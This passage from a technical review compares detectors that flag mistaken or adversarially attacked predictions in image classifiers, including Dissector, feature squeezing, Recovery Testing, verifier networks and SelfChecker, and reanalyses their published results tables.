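Dissector, published in 2020, trains small classifiers like those that Kaya and colleagues attached to middle layers. Each of these sub-models keeps the base model's layers up to some point, frozen, and adds a new output layer. Dissector then measures how strongly each sub-model supports the base model's final answer *ŷ*. If *p*ₖ(*c*) is the probability that sub-model *k* gives to class *c*, its support is

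*s*ₖ = *p*ₖ(*ŷ*) / (*p*ₖ(*ŷ*) + *p*ₖ(strongest other class)).

The support exceeds 0.5 when the sub-model also predicts *ŷ*. Dissector averages these values, giving more weight to later layers, and treats a low average as a warning. This average keeps information that SelfChecker's vote discards. A sub-model that gives 45% to *ŷ* and 50% to a rival class has a support of 0.47, while one that gives 5% and 90% has a support of 0.05. SelfChecker would count each as one layer against the prediction.

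Dissector assumes that a valid input gathers support for its final class as it passes through the network. It is meant for inputs that a model cannot handle reliably, rather than for attacks. If an attack takes effect in an early layer, every sub-model after that layer could support the wrong class.

### Stability when the model or the input changes

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, runs the base model on the original image and on a simplified copy, made for example by storing each pixel with fewer bits or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the probabilities for two classes change from 90% and 10% to 20% and 80%, the total is 1.4, out of a possible 2. When there are several simplified copies, the detector uses the largest total.

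Rounding removes much of a small change. Three bits per pixel give eight brightness levels, 0.143 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift of 8/255 moves only about 22% of evenly distributed pixel values to a different level. The method needs no training beyond choosing a threshold on clean images. It assumes that simplification damages the attacker's changes more than it damages the picture. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues note in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) that coarse simplification can change the predictions for clean images, which raises the false-positive rate.

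Model mutation testing, proposed in 2019, changes the network instead of the image. It makes many copies of the base model, each with small random changes such as noise added to the weights, and discards copies that have become much less accurate. The suspicion score is the share of the remaining copies that label the input differently from the base model. A sequential test adds one copy at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way, so clear cases need fewer copies. The method assumes that adversarial inputs lie close to a boundary between classes, where small shifts of the boundary change the label. An attack that pushes the input well past the boundary, towards a confident wrong answer, would weaken this signal.

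*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) checks whether a model processes a suspicious input in the same way as some trusted images. The method samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each set, it measures the loss on a few trusted images and on the suspicious input, using the model's own prediction as the input's label. If the model processes them in the same way, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation counts as suspicious. For image classifiers, the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a normal input only has to resemble one class.

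This test needs no model of normal features, so an attacker cannot pass it just by imitating them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed it mainly for backdoors, and their evidence on adversarial examples is preliminary. Their theory also fits backdoors better. They argue that an abnormal mechanism must use directions in weight space that hardly affect clean predictions, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. But an adversarial example may exploit the same weights the network uses for clean images.

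### Rebuilding earlier layers from the last one

The detector of Yun and colleagues, revised in 2026, combines a test of agreement between layers with a test of stability. It starts from a hypothesis about how an attack spreads through a network, which they call the "few large shifts" assumption. Take a clean image *x* and an altered version *x′*, and let *z*ₖ be the features at layer *k*, with *D*ₖ values. The average squared change at that layer, and its growth from one layer to the next, are

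*d*ₖ = ||*z*ₖ(*x′*) − *z*ₖ(*x*)||² / *D*ₖ and *A*ₖ = *d*ₖ₊₁ / (*d*ₖ + ε_A),

where ε_A is a small constant that prevents division by zero. According to the assumption, an attack makes *A*ₖ unusually large at one or a few steps, and those steps account for much of the total of all the *A*ₖ. To define "unusually large", Yun and colleagues measured *A*ₖ for three harmless changes, namely random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They set the bound for each step at the mean plus three standard deviations.

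They then compared pairs of images across 12 combinations of dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and network (two ResNets and two VGGs). At least one step exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of harmless ones. Among attacked pairs, the share was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for FGSM, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The largest growth was most often at the step to the logits on CIFAR-10, between two late groups of layers on CIFAR-100, and at the first step in the VGG networks on ImageNet. A detector that monitored only one part of the network would therefore miss many of these shifts.

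The test's design partly explains the gap between 87.5% and 3.6%. The harmless pairs came from the same three kinds of change that set the bounds, so few of them could exceed those bounds. Also, if we ignore the small constant, the product of all the *A*ₖ is the total growth from the input to the logits. This growth is large by definition for an adversarial example, because a tiny change in its pixels causes a large change in the output, while a crop or a flip changes many pixels a lot and usually has little effect on the output.

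The more informative part of the assumption is that the growth is concentrated. A 10,000-fold growth over eight steps could come from growth of about 3.2-fold at every step, but in the attacked pairs the largest *A*ₖ made up 70% of the total on average. Yun and colleagues give no matching figure for harmless pairs, so it is unclear how well concentration alone separates attacks from harmless changes.

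A detector in use has no clean copy of the suspicious image, so it cannot compute *A*ₖ. Yun and colleagues instead use small networks, called recovery modules, trained on clean images. Each module estimates the features of one earlier layer from those of the last layer before the logits. Recovery Testing (RT) measures the squared error *e*ₖ of each estimate. If an attack has changed an earlier layer in a way that doesn't match the last one, the estimate for that earlier layer should be wrong.

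The score depends on the size of the errors and on how unevenly they fall across the layers. With *n* rebuilt layers,

RT(*x*) = [log *n* − *H*(softmax(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ))] · log((*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*).

The softmax function turns the errors into shares, and *H* is their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The bracket is therefore 0 when all layers have the same error and close to log *n* when one layer's error is much larger than the others. For four layers with errors of 3 each, RT is 0. For errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, which have the same average, the bracket is 1.38 and RT is 1.51.

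The softmax responds to differences between errors, not their ratios, so the scale of the features matters. If the errors were 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, one layer would still have nine times the error of the others, but the bracket, which measures concentration, would be only about 0.0006. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, dropping the bracket lowered the average AUC by 1.0 point, while dropping the size of the errors lowered it by 10.0. Most of RT's success therefore came from the total rebuilding error.

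Yun and colleagues also prove that the error at a layer must rise if the attack changes that layer's features by more than the change in their rebuilt version plus twice the largest error on clean images. An attack can avoid this guarantee by changing the features of early and late layers in a matching way.

RT cannot check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to rebuild them. A second test, Logit-layer Testing or LT, covers that step by changing the image slightly and comparing the effect on the output with the effect on the features. It uses up to six learned transformations. Each begins as one that leaves the image unchanged, and training on clean images adjusts it to alter the features while keeping the prediction stable. For transformation *g*, let Δ*ℓ* be the squared distance between the new class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and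 0 elsewhere. Let Δ*z* be the average squared change in the features of the selected layers. Then

LT(*x*) = average over *g* of [log(*H*(*p*)·Δ*ℓ* + ε) − log(Δ*z* + ε)],

where *p* is the vector of class probabilities for the original image and ε is again a small constant. A high score means that the prediction is uncertain and changes a lot even though the features change little. If a transformation changes the predicted class, Δ*ℓ* is at least 0.5. The entropy *H*(*p*) gives more weight to inputs near a boundary between classes. Without it, the average AUC of LT fell by 17.9 points, and without Δ*z* it fell by 16.7.

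The two scores have different scales, so the detector converts each into a percentile among clean images and then into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The combined score, RLT, is the sum of the squares:

RLT(*x*) = RT_norm(*x*)² + LT_norm(*x*)².

An RT at the 99.5th percentile becomes 2.58, which adds 6.6 to the sum when squared, while an LT at the median adds nothing. If the two scores were independent on clean images, 5% of those images would have an RLT above 5.99, so a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would flag this input. Squaring also raises the sum for unusually low scores. The combined score can therefore still flag an attack that produces an extremely confident wrong answer, where the entropy is near zero and LT is low.

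LT detects some attacks that the growth between layers does not reveal. In the paired comparison, LT exceeded its bound for 9.6% of Carlini-Wagner inputs and 11.4% of AutoAttack inputs in which no step had exceeded its bound. Both signals missed 14.0% of Carlini-Wagner inputs and 8.9% of AutoAttack inputs.

The whole detector trains only on clean images. To set the threshold for a false-positive rate α, it sorts the scores of *n* further clean images and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, that is the 4,751st score. This keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below the target as long as future clean inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. The rate can far exceed the target when they don't. Strong pixelation raised it from about 5% to 78.8%, and a new threshold chosen on pixelated images brought it back to 4.9%.

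For ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, the standard version of the detector adds 1.49 times as many parameters as the base model has. A smaller version adds 0.24 times as many and loses less than 0.3 points of AUC in a test on CIFAR-100. BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large external network, adds 11.9 times as many.

### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the base model unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier begins as a copy of the base model and outputs its own class probabilities π. If the base model predicts *ŷ*, the suspicion score is

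*A*(*x*) = 1 − π(*ŷ* | *x*).

This score carries more information than checking whether the two answers match. If the base model predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7, whichever class the verifier ranks first. The system rejects the input if the score reaches the threshold for cats.

Each predicted class has its own threshold because some classes are harder for the verifier than others. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the clean calibration images that the base model labels as a given class and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. About 5% of clean images in every predicted class should trigger an alarm. If a class has fewer than 20 calibration images, the system uses a threshold computed from all classes.

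Most of the work is in the training. For a training image with true class *y*, the method picks a wrong class *r* and searches, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, for an altered image *u* that minimises

CE(base model, *r*) − CE(verifier, *y*) + 0.05 · *G*(*u*, *r*).

CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the named network gives the named class a high probability. The search pushes the base model towards *r* and the verifier away from the true class. The last term, *G*, is small when the base model's activations look like those of clean images of class *r*. To compute it, the method selects up to 256 activations per class that best distinguish real members of the class from attacks aimed at it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these patterns activation signatures and discard them after training, so each test input needs only one pass through each network.

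The verifier then learns to give these altered images their original labels. A separate loss term keeps the verifier's probabilities on clean images close to those of the base model. In effect, the verifier is an adversarially trained classifier used only as a check. This keeps the base model's higher accuracy on clean images, which was 93.4% on CIFAR-10 compared with 85.7% for the verifier. These figures imply that the two networks disagree on at least 7.7% of clean images. The system rejects only about 5.6%, so it must accept some predictions even though the verifier gives another class the highest probability.

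The signatures contributed little to detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a version without them that detected attacks better but was less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Detection depended mainly on training against attacks that target the verifier.

### Graphs of a network's activity

Two detectors from 2026 train another network on a graph of the base model's activity. NeuroTrace (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues) represents each active channel or neuron as a node. Each node stores the mean, size and sparsity of its activation, and edges store the weights that connect it to the next layer. The base model's weights are the same for every input, so the graphs of two inputs differ only in which nodes are active and in their values. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, then learns to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of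 attacked inputs.

Ben Hmida and colleagues assume that an attack disturbs the flow of information throughout the network, whereas Yun and colleagues expect a few large local changes. Good results for NeuroTrace don't show which assumption is right, because its graph network can learn from either pattern. An ablation that removed the edges or some of the layers would help distinguish them, but Ben Hmida and colleagues leave ablations of the nodes and edges to later work.

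The running time is also unclear. Their analysis of ResNet-20 puts extraction at 15 to 25 milliseconds per image in batches, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds per graph from start to finish. Each graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges and takes up 5.3 megabytes. They recommend the method for audits and investigations after an incident, where delays matter less.

Replacing the base model changes the features that layer-reading detectors use. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem. Its graph is much smaller, with one node for each of four stages of the network. A small trained layer compresses each stage into 128 numbers, and the similarity between nodes determines how strongly they connect. When a new network replaces the old one, the graph detector stays frozen, while the method trains new compression layers and small correction networks that adjust each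 new node using the matching node from the old network.

This adaptation raised the old detector's AUC on new networks from 0.30, which is worse than guessing, to an average of 0.88. A detector trained from scratch averaged 0.84, but it did better than the adapted one when only 1% of the data was available. The corrections also require the old network to process every input alongside the new one, even after it has been replaced.

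### Self-checking in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers of safety-critical systems have long built software that can withhold an answer it cannot support. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to machine learning, describing nine designs that can reject a prediction instead of passing on a likely mistake. These include self-checking classifiers, watchdog timers, recovery blocks and voting among several models. The rest of the system then has to handle the rejection. For example, a car that cannot read a road sign might consult its GPS data or hand control to the driver.

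N-version programming, an older technique, runs several versions of a program and compares their results. It helps only if the versions fail on different inputs. Khokhar and colleagues therefore measure how often classifiers disagree and how often all of them are wrong on the same input, which they call a double fault. Checks inside a single network have more trouble meeting this condition, because each layer computes its features from the previous one, so an error can pass through all the later layers.

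## Detection rates on ordinary mistakes and on attacks unaware of the detector

When an error passes through most of a network's layers, those layers support the wrong answer, so SelfChecker is unlikely to raise an alarm. In Xiao and colleagues' 2021 tests on unaltered images, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of the base models' wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones. In the 2022 tests under attack, SelfChecker++ had a higher detection rate but also raised more false alarms.

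### Mistakes on unaltered images

The 2021 tests covered ten combinations of network and dataset, using ConvNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset supplied 10,000 test images, and the results are averages over three runs. Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with Dissector, which measures how strongly the middle layers support the final answer, with ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate confidence, and with SelfOracle, a tool for self-driving cars. The averages over the ten combinations were:

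| Checker | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.00% | 59.30% |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.72% | 57.83% |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.31% | 10.25% |

SelfChecker and Dissector caught nearly the same share of mistakes, but SelfChecker's F1 is higher because its false-positive rate was about a quarter of Dissector's. ConfidNet caught fewer mistakes than either. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since ConfidNet learns from the base model's training images, and the base model gets so few of those wrong that ConfidNet has hardly any mistakes to learn from.

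The results varied widely between datasets. Each cell of the next table shows the percentage of mistakes flagged, followed by the percentage of correct predictions flagged. ResNet-20 on MNIST and ConvNet on CIFAR-100 appear only in the 2022 paper.

| Dataset and network | Mistakes in 10,000 | SelfChecker | ConfidNet | Dissector | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 64 | 62.5 / 0.2 | 60.9 / 0.6 | 60.9 / 0.2 | 18.8 / 4.4 |
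| MNIST, VGG-16 | 113 | 74.3 / 0.3 | 62.0 / 0.5 | 68.1 / 0.3 | 20.4 / 4.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet-20 | 54 | 59.3 / 0.3 | 50.0 / 0.5 | 46.3 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 787 | 41.6 / 0.5 | 38.1 / 0.7 | 47.7 / 4.0 | 9.5 / 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 625 | 46.9 / 0.9 | 43.4 / 1.0 | 48.5 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 726 | 51.8 / 1.0 | 47.7 / 1.1 | 55.0 / 3.8 | 9.6 / 5.7 |
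| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,955 | 61.9 / 2.0 | 58.6 / 2.3 | 61.4 / 9.8 | 5.0 / 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 783 | 49.3 / 1.2 | 43.2 / 3.0 | 53.8 / 4.5 | 6.4 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 792 | 52.2 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 1.0 | 48.0 / 4.9 | 7.1 / 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 5,596 | 92.3 / 48.5 | 82.5 / 63.9 | 73.2 / 18.6 | 30.2 / 27.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3,321 | 84.2 / 6.6 | 78.2 / 16.2 | 82.8 / 23.8 | 10.5 / 7.9 |
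| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 3,048 | 81.0 / 7.1 | 61.2 / 13.6 | 75.2 / 21.6 | 11.3 / 7.6 |

On MNIST with ConvNet, the rates imply that SelfChecker caught 40 of the 64 mistakes with 23 false alarms, while Dissector caught 39 with 24. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the two caught almost the same share of mistakes, but SelfChecker raised about 440 false alarms and Dissector about 1,590.

On Fashion-MNIST, Dissector caught more mistakes than SelfChecker with all three networks, but its false-positive rate was roughly four to eight times as high. Each checker ran at a single setting, so the results don't show how many mistakes Dissector would catch at SelfChecker's false-positive rate.

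SelfChecker flagged nearly half of the correct predictions in only one case, ConvNet on CIFAR-100. Adding this case and the MNIST result raised its average false-positive rate from 2.04% to 5.77%, while average detection rose only to 63.10%. Yet its F1 in the ConvNet case was 80.12%, well above its average. ConvNet misclassifies 56% of these images, and at that error rate even a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 71.8%. SelfChecker selects layers by their F1 on validation images, so on an inaccurate network it can favour layers that flag many images.

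### SelfOracle and the driving tests

SelfOracle is a weak competing detector on still images because it uses only the image, not the classifier's layers. Stocco and colleagues published it in 2020. It was designed to warn when a self-driving car meets conditions that its network cannot handle. The version in these tests uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A large rebuilding error suggests that the image is unlike the training images.

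This is a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, since the test images come from the same source as the training images. A shirt that the classifier mistakes for a coat may be as easy to rebuild as any other shirt. Xiao and colleagues add that SelfOracle suits video whose frames change little from one to the next, rather than sets of unrelated pictures. On CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, SelfOracle flagged 5.0% of the mistakes and 4.0% of the correct predictions, only slightly better than random alarms. SelfChecker's lead over ConfidNet and Dissector is therefore much better evidence for its method than its lead over SelfOracle.

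For the driving tests, Xiao and colleagues used SelfOracle's own published data and two trained networks that predict steering angles, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. They turned the task into a choice between normal and anomalous steering. They could not test ConfidNet or Dissector, which need class probabilities that a steering network doesn't produce. The test recordings held 134,820 images for DAVE-2 and 250,830 for Chauffeur, and the reported rates imply one decision for every 30 images.

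| Network | Checker | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | SelfChecker | 201 of 203 | 402 | 9.37% | 49.88% |
| DAVE-2 | SelfOracle | 156 of 203 | 313 | 7.29% | 46.43% |
| Chauffeur | SelfChecker | 114 of 122 | 376 | 4.56% | 37.25% |
| Chauffeur | SelfOracle | 99 of 122 | 393 | 4.77% | 32.25% |

On Chauffeur, SelfChecker caught more anomalies with slightly fewer false alarms. On DAVE-2, it caught 45 more anomalies but raised 89 more false alarms, so the better choice there depends on how much harm each kind of error does. About two-thirds of SelfChecker's alarms were false on DAVE-2, and more than three-quarters were false on Chauffeur. These results come from one run per network.

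### Independent tests of SelfChecker

Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker on CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, the only network in its published package. Their results were close to the original ones:

| Test | Mistakes caught | False alarms | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,210 of 1,955 | 164 | 61.89% | 2.04% | 72.69% |
| Replication | 1,251 of 1,955 | 239 | 63.99% | 2.97% | 72.63% |

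The replication caught 41 more mistakes than the original but raised 75 more false alarms, so the two F1 scores are almost the same. The replication supports the original result for one of the twelve combinations of network and dataset.

Pinconschi and colleagues also tried SelfChecker on small networks for tabular data, such as bank records, after changing its density estimation to make it run. They scored it by the Matthews correlation between alarms and mistakes, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. SelfChecker averaged 0.33 on the tabular networks and 0.68 on CIFAR-10. However, almost every row for the 12 bank networks lists 538 mistakes, while the networks' accuracies imply between 189 and 538, depending on the network. At least some of these scores therefore don't measure how well SelfChecker found the networks' actual mistakes.

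*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* reports a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.52 for SelfChecker, compared with 0.98 and 0.84 for its own tool, DeepInfer. This comparison is also doubtful, because Pinconschi and colleagues could not reliably reproduce one of the paper's two main results tables, in which the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions appear to be swapped.

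The broadest independent test comes from Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*. They wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels by counting the predictions that a checker flags. They ran SelfChecker on 12 networks, three for each dataset, and repeated every test 30 times with a new random selection of images. Each range in the table covers the three networks for that dataset. The ImageNet test used only ten classes.

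| Dataset | Accuracy of the networks | Mistakes flagged | Correct predictions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4–96.8% | 72.4–83.6% | 0.5–9.6% | 32.8–78.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.5–69.7% | 79.3–83.2% | 24.5–34.6% | 69.3–71.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 57.8–66.4% | 81.2–84.1% | 25.8–45.4% | 72.9–77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.2–57.9% | 87.0–89.0% | 19.5–30.7% | 71.4–81.0% |

On average across the 12 networks, SelfChecker flagged 82.7% of mistakes and 23.6% of correct predictions. Its average F1 was 69.5%, slightly higher than the 68.07% in the original tests, even though its false-positive rate was more than eleven times as high. Comparing F1 scores across networks with very different accuracies is therefore a poor way to judge how well the alarm works.

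Most of the networks in this test made far more mistakes than those in the original tests, which probably explains much of the increase in false alarms. Searching for the layers with the best F1 allows more false alarms when mistakes are common, as with ConvNet on CIFAR-100. The validation sets were also smaller, with 250 images per CIFAR-10 class instead of 1,000.

On MNIST, SelfChecker flagged 5.3% and 9.6% of the two smaller networks' correct predictions, but only 0.5% of the largest network's. At the 9.6% rate, false alarms outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. Low accuracy cannot explain the higher rates, because all three networks were about 96.5% accurate. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that the small networks had too few features for SelfChecker to use.

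As a simple comparison, they also tested a majority vote among the three networks trained for each dataset. The vote flagged 0.2% to 4.9% of correct predictions but caught only 29% to 50% of mistakes. Networks trained on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes, and the vote can't catch a mistake when most of the networks make it.

Guerriero and colleagues also swapped the labels of two digits in the MNIST training set and left the test images unchanged. SelfChecker performed poorly because it builds its densities from the training labels. If 2s are labelled as 7s in training, both the base model and SelfChecker learn to treat a 2 as a 7.

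### Attacks that target only the base model

Xiao and colleagues tested the alarm of SelfChecker++ on images from four attacks, using ConvNet for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, and two tools for testing neural networks, ADAPT and RobOT. ADAPT searches for altered images that activate parts of the network earlier tests did not reach. RobOT uses how the loss responds to small changes to find images useful for training a more robust network. The paper gives no perturbation budget for any of the attacks.

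All four attacks are detector-unaware. If the alarm flags most of the attacked images, those images must differ from clean ones in some way that the layers reveal. This is informative, because an attack could have left no such trace. But a single image usually has many altered versions that fool the base model, and each attack returns whichever version its search happens to reach. The detection rate does not measure how well the alarm would catch the other versions, which an attacker who knew about the alarm could look for.

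| Dataset | Attack | SelfChecker++, detected | SelfChecker++, false alarms | Dissector, detected | Dissector, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RobOT | 55.88% | 0.74% | 5.75% | 0.59% |
| MNIST | ADAPT | 73.48% | 0.76% | 20.70% | 0.30% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 64.35% | 0.93% | 12.41% | 0.79% |
| MNIST | PGD | 39.83% | 0.71% | 1.17% | 0.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | RobOT | 77.28% | 7.31% | 53.69% | 11.76% |
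| Fashion-MNIST | ADAPT | 84.59% | 7.70% | 76.94% | 11.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 72.31% | 7.73% | 63.66% | 11.21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 66.73% | 7.65% | 55.07% | 10.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | RobOT | 76.08% | 3.75% | 45.24% | 5.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADAPT | 73.13% | 3.75% | 33.78% | 5.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 80.92% | 4.01% | 36.74% | 5.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 76.52% | 3.56% | 17.31% | 5.55% |
| Average | | 70.09% | 4.05% | 35.21% | 5.79% |

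The average of 70.09% covers detection rates from 39.83% for PGD on MNIST to 84.59% for ADAPT on Fashion-MNIST. Across the three datasets, the average rate was 61% for PGD, 70% for RobOT, 73% for FGSM and 77% for ADAPT. PGD was the hardest to detect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so the results don't support a general ranking of the attacks.

In these tests, Dissector was the only detector used for comparison. Xiao and colleagues left out SelfOracle and ConfidNet because neither was designed to detect adversarial examples. They chose Dissector because its own paper reports higher AUCs for it than for model mutation testing or the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues.

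On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, SelfChecker++ detected more adversarial inputs than Dissector under every attack and raised fewer false alarms. Changing Dissector's threshold would not reverse this result, because matching the false-positive rate of SelfChecker++ would require a stricter threshold, which could only lower Dissector's detection rate.

The MNIST results are harder to interpret because Dissector raised fewer false alarms there. Xiao and colleagues chose its threshold by F1 on validation images. If these were ordinary images, as in the earlier tests, only about 64 in 10,000 were misclassified, and a threshold suited to such rare mistakes is likely to flag too few inputs when half of them are misclassified. Dissector may therefore be better at telling attacked digits from clean ones than its detection rates of 1% to 21% suggest. Xiao and colleagues take its uneven results as evidence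 that it is sensitive to the choice of threshold.

The version of Dissector tested may also differ from the original. Dissector's developers had not published how to build and train its sub-models, so Xiao and colleagues built their own from the description. Their version came close to the published AUCs in the same settings, but they acknowledge that other sub-model designs might give different results.

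### Natural mistakes in the attack tests

The base model's natural mistakes also count as adversarial examples in these tests, but they probably have little effect on the detection rates. The F1 scores imply that the base model misclassified roughly half of the inputs in each test. If the tests used all 10,000 ordinary test images, natural mistakes made up about 8% of the misclassified inputs for CIFAR-10, 7% for Fashion-MNIST and less than 1% for MNIST.

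Including natural mistakes may even have lowered the reported detection rates. In the ordinary test, SelfChecker caught 52% of ResNet-20's natural mistakes on CIFAR-10. If it caught the same share of them in the PGD test, its detection rate for PGD images alone would be about 79%, compared with the reported 76.5%.

### More false alarms than in the ordinary tests

SelfChecker++ uses the same alarm as SelfChecker, and the attack tests used networks and datasets that also appear in the ordinary tests. The false-positive rates should therefore be similar, but they are much higher in the attack tests:

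| Network and dataset | SelfChecker, ordinary test | SelfChecker++, attack tests | Dissector, ordinary test | Dissector, attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, MNIST | 0.23% | 0.71–0.93% | 0.24% | 0.30–0.79% |
| ConvNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.51% | 7.31–7.73% | 4.03% | 10.98–11.76% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.64% | 3.56–4.01% | 4.93% | 5.07–5.85% |

Xiao and colleagues give no reason for the increase. It may come from how they count false alarms, since an alarm on an attacked image counts as false if the base model still classifies the image correctly. But the number of such images should differ between attacks, and the false-positive rate hardly changes between attacks on the same dataset, which is evidence against this explanation.

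On Fashion-MNIST, the rates of both checkers rose by about seven percentage points, which suggests a difference in something they shared, such as the trained network or the clean images. That explanation fits CIFAR-10 less well, because the rate for SelfChecker++ rose about sixfold there and Dissector's rose only slightly. SelfChecker++ may also have had a looser setting. Xiao and colleagues mention choosing its threshold on validation data, although it is fixed at 0.5 in their algorithm.

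The 70.09% detection rate should be paired with the 4.05% false-positive rate from the same tests, not the 2.04% rate from the ordinary tests. SelfChecker++ might have detected fewer attacks at the setting that produced a 0.64% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10.

### Newer detectors under the same kind of test

More recent detectors score higher on detector-unaware attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested NeuroTrace, which classifies graphs of a network's activity, against six attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Three of the attacks (FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD from AutoAttack) use the base model's gradients. The other three, including Square, are black-box attacks. With a separate detector for each attack, accuracy, F1 and AUC were all above 96%.

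These figures are not directly comparable with those for SelfChecker++. For each attack, NeuroTrace was trained on 800 clean and 800 attacked images, then tested on new images from the same attack. The layers used by SelfChecker++ were selected using ordinary mistakes. Training on an attack lets a detector learn the marks that attack leaves, and a budget of up to 0.3 allows those marks to be large.

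Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained one detector on a mixture of six attacks and tested it on each. They note that this does not test the detector on unseen attacks, since it was trained on examples of all six. For a harder test, they trained on the gradient-based attacks and tested on the black-box ones, then did the reverse. They report that the signal carries over between the two groups. This makes it less likely that NeuroTrace has only learned features specific to one attack, but none of the six attacks was designed to avoid detection.

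Yun and colleagues train their detector and set its threshold on clean images alone, so it does not learn from the attacks used in the test. Its combined score, RLT, performed strongly against standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested it on several families of convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their results are therefore better evidence that ordinary attacks disturb a network's layers in a way a detector can recognise without having seen any attacks.

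## What the advice-accuracy gains amount to

An alarm improves accuracy only if the replacement answer is right. SelfChecker's advice barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. SelfChecker++ raised average accuracy by 20.89 percentage points, but about half of the inputs in those tests were adversarial. On CIFAR-10, it would probably lower accuracy if adversarial inputs were rare.

### Advice on ordinary images

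On datasets with ten classes, SelfChecker's advice raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 0.65 points.

The advice changed more answers than these small net changes suggest. Because SelfChecker keeps an alarm only when its advice differs from the prediction, every false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The number of mistakes the advice corrected therefore equals the net change in right answers plus the number of false alarms. The last two columns of the table give this calculation, using the alarm rates from the same tests on 10,000 images.

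| Dataset and network | Base model | With advice | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 99.36% | 99.37% | 24 | 23 |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 98.87% | 99.21% | 65 | 31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 92.13% | 92.34% | 68 | 47 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 93.75% | 93.78% | 84 | 81 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 92.74% | 92.80% | 97 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.45% | 80.63% | 182 | 164 |
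| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.17% | 92.41% | 131 | 107 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.08% | 92.11% | 62 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.79% | 66.16% | 376 | 439 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 69.52% | 68.85% | 426 | 493 |

In the eight tests with ten classes, the advice corrected about 713 mistakes and changed about 603 right answers to wrong ones. Only the gain for VGG-16 on MNIST is clearly too large to be due to chance. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, SelfChecker raised about 413 true alarms, but its advice was right for only 62 of them, or 15%. Picking one of the other nine classes at random would be right 11% of the time.

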